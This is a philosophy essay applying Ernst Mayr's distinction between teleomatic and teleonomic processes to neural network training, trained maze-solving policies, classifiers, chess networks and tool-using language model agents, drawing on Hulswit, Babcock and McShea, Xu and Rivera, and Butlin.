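A person may drop a stone to crack a nut, but the stone falls just as it would if it had slipped. A defender of the claim that training is teleomatic can likewise argue that the engineers want a figure that finds food, but the updates have no more purpose than the falling stone. Mayr seems to support this argument in a passage against the view that feedback is the essence of goal-seeking. Junger's extracts include Mayr's remark that the person who set the thermostat, not the thermostat itself, determines the temperature of a house, and that a torpedo does not determine which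 ship it will be shot at.

Hulswit retells a similar case from Peirce. A man who wants to shoot a flying bird aims a little ahead of it. His aiming is directed to an end, but once the bullet has left the rifle, only blind mechanical causation remains, so the bullet doesn't follow the bird if it swerves.

The defender is right about where the purpose comes from, but a program could still control the run. The stone and the bullet carry no instructions, whereas the script keeps operating. Halfway through the run, while the engineer is asleep, the learning rate drops because of a line she wrote the day before. The computer calculates the loss for every update using a formula she chose. Similarly, after someone sets a thermostat and leaves the house, the setting still determines when the heating comes on. Mayr calls feedback devices mere executive mechanisms that operate while a program is being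 carried out. On that view, the update rule would not be the source of the goal, but the script does contain the loss, which corresponds to the thermostat's setting.

The turtle's program also came from outside her, through natural selection, yet Mayr considers her crawl up the beach teleonomic. So a process isn't teleomatic just because its goal comes from outside it.

### What a blind step can do

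The defender can also retreat to the smaller claim that the run is programmed but the updates are teleomatic. One kind of process can be made up of processes of another kind. As the turtle crawls up the beach, for example, salts diffuse across the membranes of her nerves, and diffusion is teleomatic.

On a chip, however, even the smaller claim is not quite right. The computer subtracts a tenth of the slope from a stored number because the script instructs it to, and the teleomatic processes are further down, in the electric currents. Mayr asks whether one could explain a computer strictly by natural laws, without reference to information and instruction, and he clearly expects the answer to be no. If an engineer instead solved the one-weight model by putting a hot iron bar in a room at 20 degrees and reading off its temperature, natural law would carry out the updates, and the engineer would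 only have arranged the room.

Nor does a single update reach an end, any more than one wingbeat takes a bird south, so neither of Mayr's terms fits it.

Welper proved that gradient steps can trace a Turing machine, so little follows from the fact that the update rule uses no information about the next valley. He aimed to show that if any algorithm can find good weights for a network, gradient descent can find the same weights, provided someone first builds a suitable larger network around the original.

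The first update copies the correct answers from the training data into the weights of the added part. It also flips a switch, so the network's output comes from the added part alone. After that, each update simulates one step of the machine. When the machine halts, the last update flips the switch back, and the original network gets its weights from the machine's tape. The loss is ordinary squared error, and training stops when it falls below a threshold fixed in advance.

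The algorithm can be anything that a computer can finish in the memory provided. Because the numbers have finite precision, it could try every possible setting of the original network's weights and keep the best, which gradient descent supposedly can't do. Every update would be as blind as before, so the blindness of each step doesn't make the whole sequence blind.

The construction may need very wide layers, though. For a machine with ten states and two tapes of twenty cells each, Welper's limit on the width of each added layer is about 4.4 quadrillion units in the version where the loss never rises, and 120 in the version where it sometimes rises. Both versions need some further width that grows with the amount of training data. The proof is no reason to think that an ordinary loss landscape contains a program. It removes one argument for the training claim, but the evidence against that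 claim in ordinary training is still the script.

### Are laws of nature programs too?

Hulswit attacks Mayr's distinction by arguing that falling stones have programs too. He drops the phrase "coded or prearranged information" from Mayr's definition of a program because he finds its meaning far from obvious. A program is then something that controls a process and leads it toward a given end. If laws make things behave as they do, rather than just summarizing how they behave, gravity does this to a stone and the second law of thermodynamics does it to a hot iron bar. Hulswit concludes that we may as well call laws built-in programs. Peirce had gone further, writing that one might "without falsity" consider gravity a final cause, since it destines things to approach the centre of the earth.

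Hulswit also denies that being automatic distinguishes teleomatic processes from teleonomic ones. Mayr calls teleomatic processes automatic, but he also says that teleonomic ones are strictly causal and mechanistic, so the turtle is as automatic as the stone. This criticism seems right, so the fact that a training run is automatic is no evidence that it is teleomatic.

The argument about laws is weaker, because Hulswit leaves out the words that separate a program from a law, and without them the two naturally look alike. He does have a reason, since Mayr never properly explains "coded", and the loaded die suggests that Mayr had no firm idea of what it meant in 1974.

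Hulswit's essay helps make the phrase more precise. Mayr holds that a program is something material. Hulswit replies that the same information can be inscribed in different materials, and that the same material can carry different information. This is a good objection, and it also gives a test for programs. The training script counts as a program because the engineer can copy it to another computer and get much the same run, or put a different script on the first computer. The law of cooling does not, because nobody can take it out of the iron and put in another law. The loaded die is a borderline case because the cheat can move the lead to a different face, but there is no code to copy.

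The outcome of this argument matters little for the claim that training is teleomatic. If Hulswit is right, everything that tends toward an end has a program, so nothing is teleomatic, including training. If he is wrong because laws aren't coded, the training script is still coded. The defender's remaining option is to treat the update rule as a law of nature for the weights, since it applies to all of them without exception. But the copying test places the update rule with programs, because an engineer can replace plain gradient descent with Adam by editing a line, even in the middle of a run.

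### Four boundaries

The answer depends heavily on what one counts as training. A script can do more than run a fixed number of updates. It can test the network on validation mazes, which are never used for training. It can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at various moments, and return to an earlier one if training goes badly. One could also count the engineer's whole project of writing a script, looking at the results and trying again. The table applies Mayr's 1974 definition, the one that most readily includes machines, to four possible boundaries of training.

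| What counts as training | What controls it | How it ends | In Mayr's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | The update rule, applied to the slope on one batch | It has no end state, being a single step | Neither term applies: a program carries it out, but it has no end of its own |
| A scripted run | The script, with its loss, data and schedule | At a number of updates set in advance | Teleonomic |
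| A run with validation-based stopping and rollback | The script, with tests on held-out mazes and saved checkpoints | When the test score stops improving, with a return to the best checkpoint | Teleonomic, and much less like a fall |
| A development project | People, perhaps with the help of AI agents, who choose losses and restart runs | When the people in charge are satisfied or give up | Goal-directed, but no single program exists beforehand |

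A training run with rollback has little in common with a falling stone. Suppose the script tests the figure on the held-out mazes after every 1,000 updates, and the figure finds the food in 61, 72, 79, 81, 80, 78 and 77 per cent of them. The script contains an instruction to stop after three tests in a row without a new best score, so it stops after 7,000 updates and restores the weights from update 4,000. The training loss may still have been falling, in which case the run stopped before using up its potential. A stone falls until it reaches the ground, and it does not then return to an earlier point in its fall.

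The script can also roll back in the middle of a run, reloading the last checkpoint if the loss spikes and continuing with half the learning rate. Peirce, as Hulswit quotes him, describes a tendency to an end in almost these terms, saying that if something blocks one line of mechanical causation, another brings about the result. Mayr would count this only as feedback, so he would have to look at the script itself, where he would find the target (the best score on the held-out mazes) and the instructions for reaching it.

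The development project poses a different difficulty. Nobody doubts that it has goals, but they can change. The engineers may find that the figure reaches the food by bumping along the walls, decide that this is unacceptable, add a penalty for bumping to the loss, and start again. Peirce used the term "developmental teleology" for cases where purposes change while someone pursues them. Hulswit's example is a plan to write a paper on one subject that turns into a plan to write about another.

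Mayr's definition doesn't fit such a project well, because a teleonomic process needs a program that exists before it starts, and the engineers rewrite their scripts as they go. The script controls each run but changes over the course of the project. Vitale quotes the geneticist François Jacob on a related point, that people add or delete information in a computer program in light of results, whereas experience cannot rewrite DNA. In the 1997 interview, Mayr treats purposive activity based on planning as a separate category from the teleonomic, and his example is a pride of lions that splits up to surround its prey. The engineers' work also belongs in this category. MacNeill would keep the old word "teleology" for cases like this, in which rational beings start and control the process.

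The engineers could also hand some of this work to an AI agent, itself a trained policy, that reads the test results, changes the loss and restarts the run. After the agent edits the training script, the run is as programmed as before, since the origin of a program doesn't matter to Mayr. But the agent complicates the two-level reading, which puts training and its product, the trained policy, at separate levels. Here the behaviour of one trained policy is part of the training of the next network. If that behaviour is teleonomic, as the policy claim holds, then training in this wide sense is partly teleonomic too.

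## The trained weights as a program

After training, a fixed calculation gives the probabilities of the figure's four possible moves in the maze, so the same layout always gives the same probabilities. A simple network with a million weights does about a million multiplications per move, in an order that doesn't depend on where the food is. If following fixed rules makes a process teleomatic, then the trained policy is teleomatic.

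However, training is also a fixed calculation, and it includes the policy's calculation. To train on a batch of 64 mazes, the software runs the network before every move of every attempt, which makes 3,200 runs per update if an attempt averages 50 moves. It then computes the gradient and changes the weights by equally fixed formulas. Randomness doesn't distinguish training from the policy either, because both use it. The script draws random mazes, and the software draws each move from the network's probabilities. Both draws normally come from a pseudorandom number generator, so a programmer can repeat either process almost exactly by reusing the same seed.

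Anyone who calls training teleomatic because it only follows rules must say the same of the policy, which also only follows rules. Hulswit had already shown that being automatic doesn't distinguish the turtle from the stone.

### Determined and goal-directed at once

*Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) traces the suspicion that a mechanism can't have goals to the quarrel between Aristotle and the ancient atomists, who held that the world was only matter and void. Goals seem to require the possibility of failure. A lion usually fails to catch a gazelle, and if it always succeeded, we wouldn't need to say that it tries. But if past events fix all future ones, nothing could have turned out otherwise.

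Babcock and McShea answer that freedom is always freedom from something in particular. The helium atoms in a drifting balloon have to go where the balloon goes, but they can move anywhere within it, even if physical law fixes every collision. The main example is a self-driving car. A satellite signal guides it to a destination that somebody has chosen, while its own sensors steer it around potholes and pedestrians. The swerves look like noise relative to the route, but they are sensible responses to the road, and each has a cause in the engineers' algorithms. The car is still heading for its destination even though its parts are fully determined.

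The same goes for the policy. Suppose the figure finds the food in 94 of 100 new mazes. The weights, the maze layouts and the random draws determine every outcome, including the six failures. "It heads for the food" is still a good description of what the figure does, and a fair standard for judging the failures.

Babcock and McShea also think that Mayr brought in programs as a loophole, hoping to find some part of nature where determinism is weaker. This seems unfair, because he held that programs don't conflict with natural law. He was asking which causes direct a process, a question that makes sense even in a fully determined world. Babcock and McShea consider the objection that their car fits his definition, since a computer program guides it. They reply that their own theory, which explains goals by physical fields surrounding a system, can describe the car without mentioning a program.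 That is true, but the car still has a program.

### Two kinds of level

If everything that happens while a program runs obeys natural law, teleonomic processes can be made up of teleomatic ones. In a chip, charge flows into a storage cell until the voltage difference that drives it is gone, just as heat leaves an iron bar until the temperature difference is gone. One move of the figure consists of enormous numbers of such events, each of which happens by natural law alone. But if the weights are a program, the walk to the food doesn't happen by natural law alone, because an account of only the currents leaves out the information that determines where they go.

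The two-level reading, with training as the teleomatic level below and the policy as the teleonomic level above, doesn't fit this picture because training isn't a lower level of the policy's behavior. The figure's walk consists of the flow of charge, which happens during the walk. Training ended before the walk began, and no update is part of any step. Training is related to the walk roughly as a bird's growth is to its flight, while the currents are related to the walk as the chemistry of the bird's muscles is to its flight. The training run has its own currents, too. The nested picture therefore gives both training and the policy a teleomatic lower level, and it leaves open how to classify the higher level in either case.

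### The weights against Mayr's conditions

Mayr requires a program to be something material that exists before the process starts. The weights meet both conditions. They are stored as electric charge in the computer's memory, and they were there before the figure entered the maze. The walk doesn't change them.

The weights also control the figure's walk. If an engineer swaps in the weights of another network of the same shape and leaves the maze, the chip and the code alone, the figure goes somewhere else. But the weights do nothing without the network's architecture, the code that determines which numbers to multiply and add. Mayr's definition of a program includes instructions for using its information, so the proper candidate is the weights together with the architecture. Since training does not change the architecture, the difference between blundering about and finding food must lie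 in the weights.

The weights are the policy's own program, even though the training script produced them. Mayr described a similar case. When a turkey gobbler displays to a hen, a program in his nervous system, rather than his DNA, directly controls the movements. The genetic program laid down this second program during development, but the second program now works independently. Mayr calls it a somatic program, meaning a program of the body. Likewise, the training script produced the weights, but they now work independently of it.

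This is probably the best support in Mayr's own writings for the claim that the policy is teleonomic, but it also counts against the claim that training is teleomatic. If the weights are like the gobbler's display program, then the training run is like the gobbler's development, and development is one of Mayr's standard examples of a teleonomic process.

It remains to ask whether the weights allow for disturbances and whether they contain an end. Mayr writes that the end point must be "foreseen in the program", which is hard to check in a million numbers, so it helps to start with three. Take a corridor of nine numbered cells with food in one of them, and let the network compute:

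score = a × food's cell + b × figure's cell + c

probability of a step to the right = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

If a is 2, b is −2 and c is 0, the score is twice the distance from the figure to the food, positive when the food is on the right. With the food in cell 7 and the figure in cell 3, the score is 8, and the figure steps right with a probability of 0.9997. If somebody moves the figure to cell 8, the score is −2 and the probability of a step to the right drops to 0.12. The figure then most likely steps back toward the food, so "food-follower" is a fair name for this network.

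Hulswit objects that Mayr never explained how the same program, acting as an ordinary cause, can lead to the same end from different circumstances. The food-follower's weights do this by making the push on the figure depend on where it is, so the push points right on one side of the food and left on the other. Hulswit could answer that a program is then something general, like a habit, and that this is all he means by a final cause. We can accept his term, since it doesn't change the calculation.

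Mayr, however, requires more than recovery after a shove. A ball in a funnel also reaches the bottom from any starting point and after any knock, so Babcock and McShea count it as goal-directed to some degree. Mayr wouldn't, because feedback isn't his criterion. Sending the ball somewhere else requires reshaping the funnel, whereas the figure can be redirected by rewriting a stored number, without changing the corridor.

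### Random weights

Before training, the maze network's weights are random numbers, but the file is already as long as it will be afterwards, four million bytes for a million weights at 32-bit precision. The file is material, it exists before the figure moves, and it controls every move the figure makes, including its bumps against the wall. An engineer can copy it to another computer and get the same blundering there. It is also highly specific, since another random draw would make the figure blunder differently.

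Stored information that controls a process isn't a program unless it leads the process toward an end. Mayr makes a similar point about chemistry when he says that a large molecule's inherent properties are "not a program".

The figure may still end up in a particular place. Suppose the corridor network starts with a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = −1. With the food in cell 7, the figure in cell 3 steps right with a probability of 0.93, and this probability rises as it moves right. It stops at the right-hand wall, but in a longer corridor it would have kept going, just as Mayr's rock would fall further if there were a pit under it. The food-follower, by contrast, turns around at cell 7 with no wall nearby.

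A small network can also get an end by chance. With a = 0.3, b = −0.5 and c = 0.4, and the food again in cell 7, the score is zero at cell 5, so the figure stays around cell 5 and drifts back when moved. Mayr's account doesn't settle whether this is a program with a pointless goal or a physical process like a ball settling in a funnel. He says that each program results from natural selection, and two pages later that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. By the definition, this network has a program. Anyone who finds this absurd will want to add a condition about how the weights came to have their end. The question hardly arises for a maze network with a million weights, since nobody will ever get a maze-solver by drawing weights at random.

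### Lookup tables

Babcock and McShea imagine a self-driving car without sensors or satellite guidance. It stores a million routes, one from each of a thousand departure points to each of a thousand destinations, with every turn of the wheel fixed in advance. If it starts anywhere else, or a pothole knocks it sideways, it misses its destination. A badly trained maze network that has memorised turn sequences would fail in the same way. Mayr's 1974 article, as Hulswit quotes it, doesn't count such systems as teleonomic, because a teleonomic program has to allow for disturbances rather than simply unfold a "completely preformed Gestalt".

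A table can instead list a move for each situation. For the corridor it needs 81 entries, one for each combination of food cell and figure cell, and each entry holds "left", "right" or "stay". If the figure is shoved two cells along, the software reads the entry for the new cell and walks it back. This table and the food-follower make almost the same moves. The table is material, exists beforehand, controls the figure and copes with every disturbance possible in the corridor. Mayr's closed programs, which govern most insect behaviour, seem to be of this type, so it would be odd not to call the table a program.

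The table has no part you could identify as a blueprint of the goal. An engineer can make the food-follower wait one cell to the right of the food just by setting c to 2, but to get the same behavior from the table, she has to rewrite 17 of the 81 entries.

Even a ten-by-ten grid allows more than 10⁴² mazes in which exactly one route joins any two squares, too many for any lookup table to cover, including one stored in a million weights. A network that regularly finds food in mazes it has never encountered must therefore have compressed the task into something shorter than a list. This is good evidence against memorisation, but it reveals little about what that shorter thing is.

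### A classifier and a chess player

An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a label, such as "mouse". It has stored information, and it can be right or wrong. But it doesn't follow a course that it could be knocked off. It produces one answer in one pass through its layers, and if the answer is wrong, nothing in the network detects the error or makes a second attempt.

The closest case in Mayr to a trained classifier is the reflex. Somebody had objected that if programs make behaviour teleonomic, reflexes would be teleonomic too, and he answered "Why not?" The eyelid has a program that closes it when something comes near the eye, but the knee-jerk seemed to him a mere side effect of the way certain nerves work. By this standard a classifier's response to a photograph could be teleonomic in a minimal sense, though it seems better to say that the classifier has a program but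 no goal-directed behaviour, and that it can be a component of something that has both. For example, a machine that photographs parcels, labels them and pushes each one along until it lands in the right bin goes through a process that can go wrong and recover. Mayr similarly describes the body's adapted features as executive organs for teleonomic programs.

A chess network has to reach a win over many moves, while its opponent disturbs its progress throughout the game. Suppose the network computes each move from the current position in a single pass, without searching through possible replies. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so memory can't explain good play in the middle of a game. Winning is also a general end in Peirce's sense. As Hulswit explains Peirce, someone who wants an apple pie wants a certain kind of pie, not a particular one. A win at chess is likewise a type of ending,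 and a player can reach it by countless routes.

A sceptic will say that the network has only learned good habits. It puts rooks on open lines and attacks exposed kings because such moves tended to go with winning, and nothing in it represents winning as such. As a test, the sceptic proposes changing the rules so that the checkmated side wins. A chess program that searches, by trying out moves and replies and scoring the resulting positions, needs little more than a minus sign in front of its scores to start playing the new game. The network, which receives only the position, would keep attacking the king and lose game after game until somebody retrained it.

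The sceptic is right that the network doesn't store the end in any one place, but whether this rules out a program depends on how literally one takes "blueprint". Mayr could only infer animals' programs from their behaviour, and if a program had to store its goal separately, his examples of the turtle and the wood thrush would be undecided. So a set of habits that reliably leads to one type of ending, from positions nobody has seen before, should count as teleonomic on his account. That doesn't make it a system that represents a goal and looks for ways to reach it, which is a stronger property.

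### The maze agent and where its end is

Suppose that during training the food always lay in cell 7 of the corridor. The food-follower does well under these conditions, and so does a network with a = 0, b = −2 and c = 14, which ignores the food and heads for cell 7. With the food in cell 7, this homing network and the food-follower give the same score in every cell, so any loss computed from the training corridors is the same for both. If the food is moved to cell 2, the food-follower goes to cell 2, while the homing network still heads for cell 7 and moves back and forth around it.

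If either network is teleonomic, both are, but they have different ends. The homing network's end can be located in c, which is twice the number of the target cell. If c is changed from 14 to 4, the figure goes to cell 2 from then on. The food-follower's weights encode only a relation, "toward the food", and the input supplies the place. Mayr's open programs, such as the gosling's, have the same arrangement.

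Nobody can read the goal off a real maze network's weights like this, but a similar test is possible on its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between the input and the probabilities. An experimenter would record the activations in many mazes and look for a pattern that tracks the position of the food. In the middle of a run, she would then overwrite that pattern with the values it has when the food is in another corner, leaving the maze unchanged. If the figure heads for the empty corner and finds its way around walls to get there, the pattern functions as a target, and the weights that process it function as instructions.

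Nearly any large change to the activations alters the behaviour, so she would have to compare the result with the effects of random changes of the same size. The figure might also merely lean toward the corner, which would show only that the pattern affects steering. A detour would be stronger evidence, with the figure stepping away from the false target because the route to it leads that way. A sceptic could still call the pattern a learned rule of thumb about food-like shapes. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the policy claim. A rule of thumb that can be set to a place, and that takes the figure there by whatever route is open, is a very good example of prearranged information leading a process to an end. A network that failed the test could still have its end spread through its habits, like the chess player.

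### A language model with tools

A language model is a network that continues text. It becomes an agent when software puts it in a loop. The software gives it an instruction, such as fixing a folder of code so that its failing tests pass, and a list of commands it may use. The model produces text that includes a command, the software runs the command and appends the output, and the model continues from there. If a command fails because a file is missing, the error message becomes part of the text, and the next command may well search for the file.

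The program in this case is the trained weights together with the user's request, because the weights alone don't determine where the process ends. If the user asks for the code to be documented instead, the same weights take the process to a different end. With random weights, the original request leads only to gibberish. The request supplies the blueprint that Mayr required, and the weights supply the instructions, or know-how. Both exist before the first command. The division is much the same in the self-driving car, where the passenger supplies the address.

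As the loop runs, the text grows and may include plans, notes and to-do lists. A plan the model writes in its third turn can steer its thirtieth. Mayr described embryonic development in nearly these terms, with each stage serving as a kind of somatic program for the next. The agent's program is therefore partly open and partly produced by the agent's own earlier steps.

The deflationary reading, that the model only continues the text as somebody pursuing the goal would, may be right, but the commands still run and the tests still pass or fail. For Mayr, it makes no difference whether a process that corrects its course does so by imitation. The reading matters more when something goes wrong that doesn't resemble anything in the training data. An agent that can cope only with familiar problems is closer to the car with its million routes, but if it can also cope with unfamiliar ones, calling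 its behavior imitation no longer explains much.

The claim that the trained policy is teleonomic needs a small correction. The term can apply to the process that the weights direct when they run in a loop with an environment that responds to their outputs, such as a maze or a folder of code, but not to the weights themselves. The same weights behave like a classifier when they are prompted for a single word.

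### Measuring goal-directedness

All this assumes that we can recognise goal-directed behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a way to measure it. They compare methods of generating policies. The simplest picks a random action for every situation. Another assigns random rewards to the situations and computes a nearly optimal policy for those rewards. The most demanding concentrates rewards in a few situations, so that a good policy has to look many steps ahead. A policy's score is its probability under a more goal-directed method divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. If both methods are equally common, and p is the probability that the policy came from the more goal-directed one, the score is p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, and one with p = 0.5 scores 1.

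They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten situations and four actions per situation, including one that could always leave the situation unchanged. They solved half of the problems, gave the other half random policies, and trained a simple classifier to tell solved from random. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put, followed by how many other situations it could reach. The first clue makes sense because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the situations on average, while a policy on its way to a reward gains little by stopping before it gets there. A neural network did no better than the simple classifier.

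This experiment matters for the policy claim because of the objects it scored. In these problems a policy is a list of ten actions, and there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lists. A solved list and a random one are the same kind of object, and neither contains a reward. The score identifies the lists that behave as if they were pursuing a goal. Xu and Rivera accept this and base their definition on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the view that whether a system is an agent depends only on how well it can be described as one.

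They also tested the idea on Meta's small language model LLaMA-2-7B, which they trained further on school-level mathematics problems. They computed the loss for one version on every token (a word or piece of a word) of each answer, and for another on a single random token. They trained a classifier to tell the versions apart by their activations, then tested it on models trained on a different set of problems. It ranked these in the expected order, from one-token models as the sparsest, through ten-token models, to every-token models, and its accuracy for the every-token models exceeded 70 per cent.

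This is thin evidence about goals. The step from sparse rewards to sparse losses is an analogy, and it is not evident why learning from one token per answer would make a model more far-sighted. The classifier may have detected only how much each model had learned. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary and admit that there is no agreed ground truth to check such a measure against. Their experiment also provides no evidence about today's far more capable agents.

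Calling the maze policy goal-directed can be right or wrong about the policy, even though the description is in the observer's words. If Dennett's view is the whole story, the description is a statement about the observer, and the claim that the trained policy is teleonomic loses much of its interest. But "go toward the food" fixes all 81 entries of the corridor table in four words, and hardly any of the about 4 × 10³⁸ ways of filling in those entries have a description that short. An observer who applied the phrase to a random table would find out within a few moves that it didn't fit.

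A short description isn't necessarily a program, since "goes to the bottom" is even shorter and fits the ball in the funnel. Mayr's criterion is more useful here than a behavioural score, because a solved list of ten actions and a ball in a funnel may both look purposeful from outside. They differ in whether there is something one can copy out, alter and put back so that the same body in the same surroundings heads somewhere else. Anybody who has a trained network's weights can try this.

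## Training compared with natural selection

If a file of weights can be a program that leads a figure to food, we need to explain how that end got into the file. Mayr explained the programs of organisms by natural selection. According to MacNeill, Mayr's 1974 article concluded that programs are wholly or partly products of selection, and in 1992 Mayr added that selection constantly adjusts each program by the value of the end point it achieves. The maze network's weights have a similar history, since training adjusted them according to whether the figure reached the food. Evolution and the organism are therefore an obvious model for training and the policy. The comparison also seems to support the two-level reading, because in evolution a process without a goal produces something that has one.

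### Does selection have a goal?

Mayr wrote that "the development or behavior of an individual is purposive; natural selection is definitely not," in a passage reproduced in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), a mailing-list record. In the 1974 article, as Hulswit quotes it, he wrote that selection rewards past events, such as successful recombinations of genes, but "does not plan for the future". Selection does not favor a gene now because it would become useful in a thousand generations.

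In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala accepted that evolution isn't directed toward any particular organism. But he thought it was teleological because it was directed toward DNA that improves a population's reproductive fitness in its environment. Mayr considered this a serious misuse of the word "teleological", because a goal has to be specific, and survival and reproductive success are broad generalisations. If any general outcome could be a goal, he argued, then every line of descent would have the goal of becoming extinct, since 99.9 per cent of them have done so.

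Hulswit sides with Ayala. On Peirce's view goals are always general, so the generality of reproductive success doesn't rule it out as a goal. Extinction isn't a goal because a goal has to explain the process that leads to it, and a line's extinction doesn't explain how the line arose. Reproductive success helps explain how a line came to have its traits, since hawks have sharp eyes because sharp-eyed ancestors left more offspring.

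This is a good reply, and it also applies to training. Most trained networks eventually get deleted, but nobody would call deletion the goal of training. Low loss is a better candidate, since the weights have their present values partly because those values lowered the loss. Still, the reply shows only that selection and training produce things whose effects explain why they exist. Mayr required a goal to be coded somewhere before the process starts, and Ayala doesn't claim that fitness is coded anywhere. They disagree more about what counts as a goal than about evolution. Mayr also called selection "an optimization process" with no definite goal.

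Hulswit also accuses Mayr of confusing teleology with orthogenesis, the discredited theory that an inner drive pushes each line of descent along a fixed course. Mayr had argued that selection isn't teleological because, unlike orthogenesis, it is flexible. Hulswit replies that if chance is real, Mayr can't insist that explanations in biology be strictly causal and mechanistic, and if it isn't, evolution could only have gone the way it did, so calling it flexible means nothing. A training run suggests a way out of this dilemma, because it shows that a process can be fully determined and still be flexible, in the sense that its result depends on its circumstances. With the same script, seed and mazes, a run repeats itself almost exactly, but if the engineer puts the food behind doors in the training mazes, it produces different weights.

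### Does Mayr call selection teleomatic?

Mayr's 1992 essay and its revised version in *What Makes Biology Unique?* (Mayr, 2004) both list the seemingly teleological processes that science can explain. Both give "the achievement of adaptedness by natural selection" its own entry, separate from teleomatic and teleonomic processes. A small revision also suggests that Mayr distinguished natural selection from natural laws. In 1992 he attributed all change in the history of the cosmos to natural laws, and in 2004 he attributed it to "natural laws and natural selection".

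He says only that selection may "at best" fit Peirce's description of finious processes, most of which he regards as teleomatic. He doubts even that, because selection often leads into fatal dead ends, evolution zigzags as the favoured traits change, and selection starts afresh in every generation. An iron bar cools toward a room temperature that stays much the same, whereas a population adapts to predators and parasites that are themselves changing, partly in response to it. So although no program controls selection, it also lacks the settled end state that a teleomatic process needs.

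Mayr's account of evolution is therefore not a precedent for the two-level reading. He describes a process without a goal producing organisms that have goals, but he doesn't put that process in the same class as the falling stone. Ordinary training resembles the stone more closely than selection does in one respect, because the loss function usually stays the same throughout a run and the weights can come to rest. The resemblance is weaker in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, because the figure's own moves determine which parts of the mazes it sees, so the training data shift as the policy changes.

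### Why a program exists and how it works

Mayr's 1961 essay offers another pair of terms that fits training and policy better. Proximate causes are those at work in an organism now. Ultimate causes are those in its evolutionary history that explain why it has the program it has. Suppose a wood thrush flew south last night. The proximate causes would include the shortening days, the bird's hormones, the weather, and the inherited program that responds to them. The ultimate cause would be that thrushes that stayed behind tended to starve, while those that left had more descendants. The two explanations don't compete, and each can be complete of its kind. Mayr thought that physicists needed to ask only "what?" and "how?", but that biologists since Darwin also had to ask "why?".

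The same two questions apply to the figure in the maze. If it turned left at a junction, the proximate explanation is the layout, the weights, the arithmetic and the random draw. The ultimate explanation is that left turns in similar places led to food during training, and the updates made them more probable. An engineer needs both explanations. If the figure keeps close to the right-hand wall, she might find a pattern in its activations that responds to walls, and so learn what to alter in the network. She might also find that the script always placed the food on the right, and so learn what to alter before training again.

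The objection that a training script is a program doesn't apply to the terms "proximate cause" and "ultimate cause", because using them doesn't require deciding whether training has a goal or runs by natural law alone. The script is part of the ultimate explanation, along with the engineer who wrote it. The terms also don't sort processes into kinds. In the 2004 chapter, Mayr explains that programs result from proximate causes that acted in the organism's evolutionary past, so an ultimate cause consists of former proximate ones. Each training update was once a proximate cause of the next set of weights, and the whole sequence is now an ultimate cause of the left turn.

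Training doesn't match natural selection perfectly. Mayr's ultimate causes act on a lineage over many generations, and he attributes the development of a single animal to proximate causes. He would presumably say the same of what a gosling learns in its first hours. If training is the counterpart of a gosling's learning, the ultimate causes of the figure's behaviour came before training, in the history of the scripts and network designs that engineers kept because they worked.

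Mayr used "teleonomic" inconsistently. In 1992 he wrote that the term deals strictly with proximate causes, but in the corresponding sentence of 2004 he wrote that it deals strictly with ultimate ones. He also changed the definition to say that a teleonomic process owes its goal-directedness to "an evolved program". Under that definition, a trained network is teleonomic only if training counts as evolution, which most readers would deny without examining the network. Yet the 2004 chapter also repeats his earlier statement that the origin of a program is irrelevant to its definition. The 1992 wording is more useful here because applying it requires examining the network.

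### What the weights are for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. According to the selected-effects theory, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, this is because hearts exist today as a result of the pumping done by earlier hearts, whereas the thumping did not help animals survive.

Larry Wright proposed a broad version of this idea in 1973: roughly, a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, so it meets Wright's condition, but poisoning people isn't its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who defend the selected-effects approach, avoid such cases by tying functions to a history of reproduction or selection, which the leak doesn't have.

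A network has no ancestors in the usual sense, so the theory needs some adjustment before it applies. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting learning from feedback as a second source of functions. Like natural selection, such learning preserves features because of their effects and builds complex systems that reliably bring about results. In Butlin's comparison, the population corresponds to the learning system, organisms' traits to its weights or dispositions, the conditions facing a new generation to an input, and the number of offspring to the feedback that determines which features persist. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, but on this account the weights that turn the figure toward the food have the function of doing so.

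A thing can have a function without having a goal, as the heart does. Butlin thinks a system has goals only if its learning takes account of how its outputs change its later inputs, and works to increase reward over a whole episode. He contrasts AlexNet with DQN. AlexNet learned to classify photographs by comparing its answers with the correct labels, and its answers had no influence on which photograph came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from changes in the score. A move may score nothing itself but make later points possible, so the training rule, a form of temporal-difference learning, passes credit back from later moves to earlier ones. On Butlin's account, AlexNet therefore has functions, while DQN also has goals and counts as an agent.

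His other verdicts follow from the same rule. A robot programmed with the route through one maze isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. A network trained by reinforcement learning becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after its weights are fixed. Language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, since their guesses during training don't affect the text they read. Developers have since trained many language models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, where each command changes what the model reads next. These models would meet his condition.

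Butlin's condition that training must be sensitive to where a network's moves lead may well be right for agency, but it seems too strict for teleonomy. An engineer could record the maze network's moves and train a second network to copy them. Butlin says that this copy wouldn't be an agent, even if it behaved identically, because its training was insensitive to where the moves led. But the recordings contain those moves only because they led to food, so the copy's behaviour indirectly has the right sort of history. Mayr's test of altering the weights and watching where the figure goes would also give similar results for both networks.

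### The same weights by chance

The trained maze network has a million weights of 32 bits each, so the odds against a random-number generator producing exactly those weights are about 10 to the power of 9.6 million to one. The corridor network has only three numbers (2, −2 and 0). If each is drawn at random from the five whole numbers between −2 and 2, the chance of getting the food-follower is 1 in 125.

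The figure with the chance weights makes the same moves as the trained one, with the same probabilities. But on the selected-effects theory its weights have no function, because nothing preserved them for their effects. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using swampman, a replica of a living adult that emerges from a swamp by chance. Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent. Under Mayr's 1992 definition, the chance network does have a program, because a program's origin doesn't matter, so its walk to the food is teleonomic.

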